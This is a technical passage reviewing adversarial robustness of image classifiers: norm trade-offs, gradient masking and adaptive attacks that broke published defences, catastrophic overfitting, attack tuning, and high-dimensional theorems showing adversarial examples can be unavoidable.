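These limits make it hard to certify the l∞ budgets on the leaderboard. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 norm of 1.74. To certify that radius with 100,000 copies, σ must be at least 0.46, almost half the range from black to white. Few small photographs would be recognisable with that much noise. In 2020, Pang and colleagues judged that certified methods were not yet as robust as adversarially trained models were under attack.

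## Robustness gains that fail against other attacks

A robust accuracy without a proof describes how a network did against one attack, in one norm, at one maximum perturbation size. A network with a high score can still fail against another attack for three reasons. Its protection may be real but limited to the kind of perturbation used in training. Its gradients may point the first attack in the wrong direction while adversarial examples remain close to the input. Or the tester may have run the first attack with poor settings, such as too few steps.

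### Equal-sized budgets allow different changes

In two dimensions, an l∞ budget allows every point in a square and an l2 budget every point in a circle. A square and a circle with the same area and centre overlap by about 91%, so a model protected against one would be almost fully protected against the other.

For images, however, an l∞ set and an l2 ball of the same volume barely overlap. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, the l2 ball with the same volume as an l∞ budget of 0.3 has a radius of about 4.1 (ignoring the limits on pixel values). A random change from the l∞ set has an l2 length of about 4.9, so it lies outside the ball. A random change from the ball alters about 30 pixels by more than 0.3, so it lies outside the l∞ set.

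The most damaging changes also differ between the two budgets. An attacker with the l∞ budget can shift all 784 pixels by 0.3, a change with an l2 length of 8.4. An attacker with the l2 budget can turn 16 pixels from black to white, changing each by more than three times the l∞ limit.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses a simple classification task to show that resisting one kind of change can make it impossible to resist another. It compares l∞ with the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes and so suits an attacker who alters a few features a lot.

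Suppose the class is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the class. A single weak feature barely predicts the class, but the sign of the sum of all 10,000 matches it 99.9% of the time.

An l∞ change of 0.06 reverses the mean of every weak feature and barely affects the strong one. An l1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature but moves the sum of the weak ones, which is typically about 300 from zero, by only 2. A classifier can therefore resist the l∞ attack by using the strong feature, or the l1 attack by using the weak ones.

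No classifier can resist both the l∞ and the l1 attack. After the l∞ attack, an input from class +1 has a positive strong feature and weak features that point to −1. After the l1 attack, an input from class −1 looks exactly the same. Whatever label the classifier gives, it is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 100%, an average of 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

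Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar limit for l∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts. They acknowledge that the distributions they analyze are much simpler than real images, so the size of the conflict on real images has to be measured experimentally.

### Protection carries over unevenly

Tramèr and Boneh trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against l∞ changes of up to 4/255, l1 changes of up to 7.8, or both. To train against both, they generated two attacked versions of each image and trained on either the more damaging one or both. The last column of the table gives accuracy against an attacker who can pick whichever norm works on each image.

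| Training | Clean accuracy | Under l∞ attack | Under l1 attack | Under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, more damaging version | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| Both, the pair | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |

The network trained against l∞ attacks lost most of its protection under the l1 attack, but l1 training still gave most of its protection against the l∞ attack. Training against both recovered much of the loss. If the two norms did not conflict, one network could have scored 66.2% against either attack, which is the lower of the scores that the two separately trained networks reached against the attacks they were trained on. The conflict therefore lowered the score by about 5 points.

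Training against both types of change also took more computation, because each extra type adds another attack to every training step. The networks trained this way reached 100% accuracy on their training data. Tramèr and Boneh suggest they may have memorised images because they couldn't learn features robust to both attacks.

The loss in accuracy was larger on MNIST. Networks each trained against one type of change reached 91% accuracy against l∞ changes of 0.3, 79% against l1 changes of 10 and 72% against l2 changes of 2. The best single network trained against all three types reached 52% when the attacker could choose among them, about 20 points below what it could have reached if robustness to one type did not conflict with robustness to another.

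No norm budget covers rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels. In the worst case, the l∞-trained network classified only about 9% correctly, compared with 6% for the ordinary network, so l∞ training had given almost no protection against these changes. On MNIST, the l∞-trained network's accuracy was 0.2%.

A network trained on both l∞ noise and rotations reached 66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could choose one or the other. When the attacker combined a smaller rotation with weaker noise, accuracy fell to 56%. On MNIST, the same combination reduced accuracy from 84% to 63%. Combining l∞ and l1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered it only from 61% to 58%.

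Linear classifiers help explain the difference. If using the full l∞ budget lowers the correct class's score by a and using the full l1 budget lowers it by b, a half-and-half mix lowers it by (a + b)/2, which is never more than the larger of a and b. A rotation's effect isn't proportional to its angle in this way. Rotating an image half as far may move a stroke off its usual pixels almost as effectively as the full rotation, and it leaves half the noise budget available.

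Tramèr and Boneh also cite Kang and colleagues, who found that ImageNet networks trained against attacks in one norm do not resist attacks in others. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks separately for l∞ and l2, so a high place in one ranking doesn't indicate how well a network would resist both kinds of attack.

### How a robust digit network came to mask its gradients

Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises because an attack can't obtain useful gradients. It can develop unintentionally. When Tramèr and Boneh attacked their l∞-trained MNIST network with l2 changes, its accuracy was 78% under both PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, but 14% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels. The network classified only 11% of images correctly under all three attacks.

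The reason lies in the first layer, which training had reduced almost entirely to a few filters that compute ReLU(α(x − 0.3)) or ReLU(α(x − 0.7)), where x is a pixel and α a positive constant. Most pixels in a digit image are black background with a value of 0. An l∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise them only to 0.3, which activates neither kind of filter, so the protection against that attack is real.

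An l2 attacker can raise a few pixels well above 0.3 and activate the filter. But the filter's slope is zero at a black pixel, so PGD has no gradient to show which pixels to raise, even though adversarial examples exist within the allowed distance. The Boundary Attack avoids this problem because it starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original.

Adding l1 and l2 attacks to the training didn't remove the gradient masking, because those attacks also relied on gradients. The network learned the same thresholds and scored 76% under l2 PGD, but 56% under all three l2 attacks combined. So even training with a strong gradient-based attack can reward a network for masking its gradients.

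### Saturation, non-differentiable steps and randomness

Saturating the softmax makes gradients vanish. Suppose the correct class's logit leads its only rival by 2, so the softmax gives the rival a probability of 12%. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change any predicted label, so every adversarial example still fools the model. But the lead grows to 200, and the rival's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is then also zero, and PGD doesn't move the input. An attack that uses the difference between the logits as its loss would still work.

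Ordinary settings can have a similar effect. Saturated sigmoid activations, for example, may explain the impossibly large distances that Hulderson measured.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven depended on misleading gradients. Attacks adapted to each of these broke six completely and one partially. The claims of the other two defences held up, including those for adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues.

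Thermometer encoding is an example of a non-differentiable step. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to the pixel usually leave the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but replaced it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Over many steps, this approximate gradient is good enough to find adversarial examples.

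Another defence resized each image at random and padded it with a random border, so an attack computed for one size and border might fail on the next. The defence's inventors had thought it computationally impossible to attack many of these combinations at once. Athalye and colleagues defeated the defence by averaging the gradient over random combinations at each step of their attack.

The table gives each defence's accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.031, as reported in its original paper and under the adapted attack. PixelDefend, the last entry, cleans the image with a generative model before classifying it. Its long chain of calculations makes the gradient vanish or explode.

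| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The second row is the most worrying for a developer. A network adversarially trained without the encoding was still 47% accurate under attack, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The attack used in training worked poorly against the encoding, so it produced weak examples and the network never learned to resist stronger ones.

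### Defences that passed their own adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. By 2020, researchers who proposed a new defence nearly always tested it against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 of these defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and found attacks that substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

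The k-Winners-Take-All defence changes the activation function, an ordinary model setting, so that each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, making the loss jump in ways the gradient doesn't capture. The defence's inventors reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly perturbed copies of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

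Another defence combined several networks using error-correcting codes. Its implementation merged their outputs by taking logarithms and exponentials in an order that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations and attacking the logits more directly cut accuracy under attack from 57% to under 5%. The original evaluation had reported nearly 40% accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.5, which already suggested a problem because an attacker with that budget can turn every image grey.

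Working gradients don't help an attack that optimises for the wrong objective. A third defence rejected images whose logits shifted unusually when it added random noise. Standard attacks produce images that are either very close to the decision boundary or classified with unusual confidence, and the defence could detect both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for images whose logits matched those of an unaltered image from another class. The defence's inventors had reported that it detected 71% of attacks, but the version with one source of noise detected only 17% of these. After Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise, it detected none.

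### The sudden collapse of one-step adversarial training

Adversarial training would take much less compute if the fast gradient sign method could replace ten steps of PGD, but training with this one-step method can collapse within a few epochs. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a run on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under seven-step PGD suddenly fell to almost zero after 19 epochs. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes another run in which the collapse came at around epoch 13. At the same time, accuracy under the one-step attack jumped on both training and test images.

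Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues studied, in which the network fits its training images too closely and gradually loses robustness. In catastrophic overfitting, the network fits the weak attack used in training, and it resists that attack even on new images while remaining vulnerable to stronger ones.

A one-step attack relies on the loss continuing to rise in the direction of the gradient. Suppose the loss instead peaks halfway to the edge of the perturbation budget, then falls back to its starting value. A single full-length step misses the peak, so the network appears robust, but an attack with steps a quarter as long finds it. Training against the one-step attack lowers the loss only where that step lands, so it can produce this shape without removing the peak.

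Measurements support this account. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) found that a network's logits on one-step and PGD examples hardly differed early in training but diverged rapidly once the collapse occurred. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, shortly before the collapse, the one-step attack began to lower the loss on a few training images instead of raising it.

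Step size affects when this happens. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) studied ATTA, a fast method that carries each image's perturbation over from one epoch to the next. Larger steps at first strengthened the training attack and made the network more robust, but steps that were too large reduced accuracy under PGD to nearly zero. At a budget of 12/255, the collapse appeared with steps of 15/255 and 18/255 when the training images had large gradients, but not when they had small ones.

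The data can also trigger catastrophic overfitting. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, produced it by making controlled changes to ordinary image datasets. The features they added helped the network classify images but weren't enough to make it robust.

The known remedies either strengthen the training attack or stop the network from exploiting it:

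- **More steps.** *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* found that multi-step examples avoid the collapse, though each added step takes more computation.
- **Adaptive steps.** *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* adjusts the step size to each image, which allows larger steps without a collapse.
- **A penalty.** The 2025 work penalises changes in the images whose loss the attack lowers. It reports that this eliminates the collapse at almost no extra cost.
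- **Dropout.** *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) attributes the failure to overfitting early in training and varies the dropout rate over time to prevent it.

### Poor attack settings can hide most of the vulnerability

One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested was an ensemble of models trained to disagree about the wrong classes. The paper that proposed it reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ budget of 0.01, using ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the budget long. Nothing in the defence's design should have masked gradients. The table shows the results as Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages.

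| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack, along the decision boundary | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

Ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, can move a pixel by the full budget but no further. An attack that starts from the original image can therefore reach the edge of the allowed range only if it never changes direction, and one that starts from a random point often can't reach the far side. This may explain the odd original result that a random start made the attack less effective. Using more than 250 steps brought no further gain, which suggests that the search had converged. Repeated runs still helped because each started from a different point.

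The choice of loss can matter just as much. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, varied the settings of an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the network. At each gradient step, the attack tightens its limit on the change if the current image fools the network and relaxes it if not. The distances found in a single run give the robust accuracy at every budget.

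Floris and colleagues tuned the attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images for each of nine adversarially trained networks. The table shows mean robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255 for three combinations of optimizer and step-size schedule. The first loss is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes.

| Optimizer and schedule | Logit lead | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
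| Adam, smaller steps when progress stalls | 64% | 96% |
| Adam, smaller steps at set times | 67% | 83% |
| SGD, gradually smaller steps | 67% | 90% |

In the first row, changing only the loss raised apparent robustness by 32 points. Testing with cross-entropy would have made the networks look almost invulnerable, while AutoAttack put their average robustness at 64%. With the logit lead, the choice of optimizer and schedule changed the result by no more than 4 points.

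In a follow-up, *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) revised the attack and searched its settings with a method that predicts promising values from earlier trials. On one network, the median distance found with cross-entropy was then within half a percent of that found with the best loss. The earlier failure probably came from how that version of the attack used cross-entropy, or from the limited search, rather than from cross-entropy itself.

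Compared with the default settings, the best tuned attacks lowered robust accuracy by 2 to 4 points on the nine CIFAR-10 networks and by 2 to 3 points on three ImageNet networks. The best step size varied more than ninefold between the CIFAR-10 networks, even with the same optimizer, schedule and loss, so settings tuned on one network may not suit another. Tuning one configuration took under five minutes on a single graphics card.

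The tuned attacks beat AutoAttack's main gradient attack on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, but by at most 1.4 points. On 1,000 test images, margins this small could partly be luck, especially since Mura and colleagues tested three configurations per network. Tuning made much less difference here than for the ensemble because the default attack was already good.

### Choosing settings by one attack's score

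Measured robust accuracy counts both the images that no attack within the budget could make the model misclassify and the vulnerable images that the attack used in the test misses. An increase in either group raises the score equally, so a search for the highest score does not favor one over the other.

Suppose one setting makes 30% of images truly robust, and the attack fails on another 5% that are still vulnerable. A second setting makes only 10% truly robust, but its gradients cause the attack to fail on another 40% that are still vulnerable. The measured robustness is 35% for the first and 50% for the second, so the search picks the less robust network. Trying more settings makes this mistake more likely, because each one adds another chance of finding a network on which the attack fails for this reason.

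The collapse of one-step adversarial training is an extreme case. A developer who kept the version with the highest accuracy against one-step attacks would save the network just after the collapse, while choosing by accuracy against PGD would save it just before. elShehaby and Matrawy tested their recommendation of shallow ReLU networks only with gradient-based attacks, so it may also fail against other kinds. A hyperparameter search scored only on transferred images carries the same risk, because lower learning rates improve that score but weaken resistance to query-based attacks.

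Adding a second attack to the hyperparameter search helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first, and PGD and its close variants tend to fail together. A safer approach is to keep at least one very different attack out of the search and run it only on the final network, as a developer does with test images. Athalye and colleagues also compare the final adaptive attack to test data.

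### A procedure for telling the failures apart

A tester can work through these checks in order, starting with the norm and budget for which the developer claims robustness.

1. **Strengthen the attack.** Add steps until accuracy stops falling, try several step sizes and losses, and restart from different points. Count an image as robust only if every run fails. A large fall means that the original attack was badly tuned.
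2. **Raise the budget.** Accuracy should keep falling and reach zero once the attacker can change the image without limit. If it levels off above zero, the attack is still failing.
3. **Try attacks that don't need the target's gradients.** At the original budget, run a query-based attack, transferred images and a random search of at least 100,000 points. If any of them succeeds where the gradient attack failed, suspect gradient masking. A one-step attack that beats a many-step attack is another sign of it.
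4. **Adapt the attack to the network.** Look for saturated, random or non-differentiable steps. Attack the logits directly, average over random draws or substitute a smooth approximation, as appropriate.
5. **Change the type of attack.** Use another norm, rotations and combinations of the two. If accuracy has held up until now and falls here, the gain is real but covers only some kinds of change.

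The order of the checks matters. A tester who started with the last one and used only PGD would have wrongly concluded that the l∞-trained digit network resisted l2 changes, which were not used in its training.

Passing the checks doesn't rule out masking. Most of the signs in the second and third checks come from a list by Athalye and colleagues, who warned that it might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the list as sufficient, and argues that it can't serve as a conclusive test. The fourth check is the hardest to replace with a checklist, because no single strategy worked against all 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

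## Why high-dimensional inputs can make adversarial examples unavoidable

Each added pixel gives an attacker another value to change, and in a linear classifier, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score. A second explanation comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and applies to every classifier, whatever its settings, if the data meet certain conditions.

### How small changes add up in a linear classifier

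A two-class linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w has one weight for each input value, and chooses the class by the score's sign. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if no value may change by more than ε, an attacker can raise the score most by moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, or lower it most by reversing every move. With n weights of equal magnitude m, each value then shifts the score by εm, for a total of εmn.

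If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of these shifts would cancel, and the total would typically be about εm√n. The aligned change is therefore √n times as effective. This ratio is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. So a classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail when an attacker changes each pixel by the same amount in a chosen direction.

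Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments fit this account. A linear model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after aligned changes of 0.25 per pixel. Training a network on randomly perturbed digits barely protected it. Depending on the type of noise, it misclassified 86% or 90% of the digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

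Since the shift is proportional to m, smaller weights might seem to help. But dividing w and b by ten divides the score of the unaltered input by ten as well. The change per pixel needed to flip the label is

|w·x + b| / (mn),

which stays the same. A penalty that shrinks all the weights together lowers the classifier's confidence without moving its decision boundary. It can improve robustness only by changing the weights relative to one another or to b.

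The argument has a gap, because the score of an unaltered input can grow with n too, and then the distance to the boundary need not shrink. Suppose every pixel is s brighter than some midpoint in one class and s darker in the other. A typical score is then smn, and the attacker must change each pixel by s to reach the boundary, however many pixels there are.

High dimension lets a classifier be accurate even when s is tiny. If each pixel also has independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the score has a standard deviation of only σm√n. The classifier is about 99.9% accurate once s√n is three times σ. With σ = 0.2 and 3,072 input values, this requires s = 0.011, or about 3 levels on the 0–255 scale. Changing each pixel by about 3 levels then brings a typical input to the boundary, although the classifier almost never errs on unaltered inputs.

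*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. The arithmetic is correct for linear models, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that deep networks behave less linearly in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack than in random directions. The argument also does not show whether a non-linear classifier could avoid the problem.

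### Concentration of measure

The geometric explanation starts from a set A that contains at least half of all inputs, weighted by how likely they are. The expansion A_b consists of A and every point within distance b of it. Writing μ for probability, the concentration function is

α(b) = 1 − inf { μ(A_b) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 }.

The function α(b) gives the largest share of inputs that any choice of A can leave outside its expansion. A space is concentrated if α(b) falls quickly towards zero as b grows.

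The standard example is the surface of a sphere of radius 1. In three dimensions, the southern half and all points within 0.1 of it together cover 55% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, they cover about 98.7%, and in 3,072 dimensions, more than 99.9999%.

On a unit sphere in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1. Each square averages 1/n, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. Points are typically 0.58 above or below the equator in three dimensions, but only 0.045 in 500 dimensions. In high dimensions, nearly all the surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole.

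Changing the shape of A can't avoid this. A half-sphere gains the least area when it expands, among all sets covering half the sphere's surface (the isoperimetric inequality). If A is the region where a classifier gives some other label, nearly every point is within a short distance of a different label, whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on a simple artificial dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. The data lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier must decide which sphere a point is on. Their attack moves a point only along its own sphere, so its true class never changes.

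Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, and μ(E) its share of that sphere. Gilmer and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average distance from a random point to the nearest error, which is approximately

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n.

As in randomized smoothing, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a cap, the part of the sphere cut off by a flat slice. In high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is nearly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The formula therefore gives the height at which a cap of area μ(E) begins, and most points lie below it, close to the equator.

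The table gives this limit in 500 dimensions.

| Error rate | Standard deviations | Limit on average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.17 |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 0.21 |

Cutting the error rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, raises the limit by only 60%. Doubling the limit would require an error rate about 6,000 times lower than 1%.

Gilmer and colleagues then trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, but their attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. For a network with so few errors, the maximum average distance under the formula is at least 0.22, so this network's errors were somewhat closer than they had to be.

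They also trained 60 networks with three architectures, the largest of which had eight layers and 29 million weights. The training sets ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the theoretical limit, so the architecture and amount of data made little difference to the distance at a given error rate.

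One of the three architectures, a quadratic network, shows how a model can be so accurate and still have errors close by. It in effect computes a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates and assigns a point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. The network makes no errors at all only if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights were outside this range, but the network still made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point has roughly equal squares, so its sum is close to the average weight, and the average was within the range. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards coordinates whose weights are too high.

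With unlimited training data, all 500 weights fell within the right range and the quadratic network had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also describes a method that, by its own analysis, gives a nearly perfect robust classifier on this dataset. The limit therefore applies only to models that make errors. The theorem doesn't support Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' description of the result as covering even an optimal classifier.

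### Any classifier on the unit cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a result for inputs whose values lie between 0 and 1, as pixel values usually do. It covers perfect classifiers too. The theorem concerns a random input x from one class and makes four assumptions:

- Every input is a point in the unit cube, [0,1]ⁿ.
- The class has a probability density over the cube, and this density never exceeds a finite number U. (A uniform distribution over the whole cube has density 1.)
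- The classifier gives every point in the cube exactly one class label, and the region with each label has a well-defined volume.
- The region with this class's label fills at most half of the cube.

Then, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

either the classifier mislabels x, or some point in the cube within l2 distance ε of x has a different label. The published theorem has exp(−2πε²), which would make the guarantee stronger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify this as a typing error and derive the version above from the proof.

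The proof transfers a known fact about Gaussian noise to the cube:

1. Start with a standard Gaussian distribution in n dimensions. If a set has probability of at least one half, its expansion by a distance t has probability of at least Φ(t). Half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat cut, are the worst case.
2. Apply the function Φ to every coordinate. This turns a Gaussian vector into a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so a step of length ε in the cube covers everything within √(2π)ε in the Gaussian space.
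3. Let A be the part of the cube with any other label. By the fourth assumption, A fills at least half the cube. Its expansion by ε therefore fills at least Φ(√(2π)ε).
4. A correctly classified input with no different label within ε must lie outside this expansion. The volume left over is at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε), which is no more than exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
5. Since the density never exceeds U, the probability of drawing an input from this leftover region is at most U times its volume.

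With U = 1 and ε = 1, the guaranteed probability is about 0.993. The number of dimensions n does not appear in the formula, but a distance of 1 becomes less noticeable when the attacker spreads it over more values. The root-mean-square change per value is 4.6/255 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.7/255, less than one grey level, on a 224 by 224 colour image. These are averages, and the theorem doesn't determine how the change is distributed. An attacker could also cover an l2 distance of 1 by changing a single value from 0 to 1.

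U = 1 is the easiest case to calculate, but it is unrealistic because the class would be uniform noise over the entire cube, and no classifier could reliably tell it from a second class with the same distribution. If ten classes each fill a separate tenth of the cube evenly, each has U = 10, and the formula gives 0.931 at ε = 1. If the classifier also assigns each class a tenth of the volume, step 3 starts from nine tenths of the cube instead of half, and the guarantee rises to 0.999.

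The result depends heavily on U. Suppose a class is uniform over a smaller cube with sides of 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions. Its volume is 0.9³⁰⁷², so U is about 10¹⁴⁰, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 10, a root-mean-square change of 46/255. Shortening each side by a tenth therefore makes the guaranteed distance ten times as large. Whether the result applies usefully to real images depends on how spread out their classes are, and measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the classes they tested are not spread out enough.

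The choice of norm also matters. For l∞ attacks, the theorem gives the same formula, but it is useless at the usual budgets. At 8/255, the right-hand side is negative even with U = 1. No general theorem could do much better, as a simple example shows. If a classifier labels inputs by whether one pixel is above 0.5, an attacker with this budget can change the label only of inputs where that pixel is within 0.031 of 0.5, about 6% of the cube.

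An attacker who can change a limited number of values by any amount is in a stronger position. Shafahi and colleagues' formula for this l0 attack is 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n), where k is the number of values changed. With U = 1 and n = 3,072, changing 128 values (about 4%) gives a probability of 99%.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier that outputs "don't know" for most of the cube, because the third assumption then fails. Shafahi and colleagues note that an attacker could still make such a classifier less useful by pushing images into the "don't know" region.

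### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a generator g produces each image from a vector z of d random numbers, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. Neural networks that create pictures often work this way. The generator must be smooth, so that a small step in z makes only a limited change to the image. In the simplest case, the change is at most a constant L times the length of the step.

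Their theorem uses the prediction-change definition, in which the attacker only has to change the label the classifier gave the original image. If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the generated images, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. The proof applies the fact about Gaussian noise from step 1 to the vectors z. Because g is smooth, a short step in z produces only a small change in the image.

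Whether a change of 2L is small depends on the length of the image vectors. If their average length is about √d, like that of the vectors z, and L is 1, the change is about 20% of an image's length when d is 100 and 2% when d is 10,000. Here d is the number of random numbers the generator uses, not the number of pixels, so a high-resolution image generated from 100 random numbers counts as a 100-dimensional input.

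The theorem's lower bound on the share of vulnerable inputs also rises with the number of classes. With two equally common classes, a step of length 1 in z can change the label of at least 68% of inputs. The minimum is 89% with ten classes and 98% with 1,000, because each class occupies a smaller region with more of its points near the edge.

The altered image in this proof is always another image that the generator could have produced. The same limit applies to an attacker who can change pixels freely, because that attacker has more options. Fawzi and colleagues show that free changes need not be much more dangerous. For any classifier, they construct another that first replaces the input with the closest image the generator can make and then applies the original classifier. The new classifier labels every generated image as before, and the smallest free change that alters its label is at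 least half as large as the smallest change that does so within the generator's images.

They compared the limit with real networks, using a generator with d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the generated images change label, as a percentage of the average image length.

| Classifier | Change to another generated image | Any change |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for every classifier | 10% | 10% |
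| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% |

Adversarial training made the network ten times as robust to unconstrained changes to the input, but the theorem's upper limit on robustness was still 50 times higher than the network's. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that their estimate of the generator's smoothness makes the limit too high. Even so, the theorem doesn't explain why these networks were so easy to fool, because far more robust networks would also satisfy it.

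A second theorem concerns transfer, where one small change to an image alters the labels that two classifiers give it. If the classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of generated images, the guaranteed share of images with such a change is only 2δ lower than the guarantee for a single classifier. With 2% disagreement, at least 79% of images have such a change within 2L. Two accurate networks must therefore share vulnerabilities if the assumptions hold. But an attacker who has only one of the networks may not find the shared change, so networks can still differ in how well they resist transfer-based attacks.

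### From a few errors to almost everywhere

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) replaces these specific data models with a general condition. Its main theorem assumes only that the space is concentrated and that the classifier's error rate is large enough. The theorem uses the error-region definition, under which an altered input counts as adversarial only if the classifier's label differs from the correct label for the altered input.

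The argument expands the set of errors twice. Suppose the error rate exceeds α(b₁) for some distance b₁. Then expanding the errors by b₁ must cover more than half of the inputs. If it didn't, the remaining inputs would make up at least half, and expanding them by b₁ would leave out at most α(b₁) of all inputs. The error rate is higher than that, so this expansion would include an error, and some remaining input would be within b₁ of it. That is impossible, because the expanded errors already include every such input. Expanding them by a further b₂ then covers all but at most α(b₂) of the inputs, by the definition of α.

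On the sphere in 500 dimensions, a bound that Shafahi and colleagues cite makes α(b) at most 0.63·exp(−499b²/2). For a classifier with 1% error, this bound gives a distance of b₁ = 0.13 to reach half of the inputs and another 0.13 to reach 99%, for a total of 0.26. The exact geometry of caps gives 0.21. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that their more general method gives somewhat larger distances, but these shrink at the same rate as n grows, in proportion to 1/√n.

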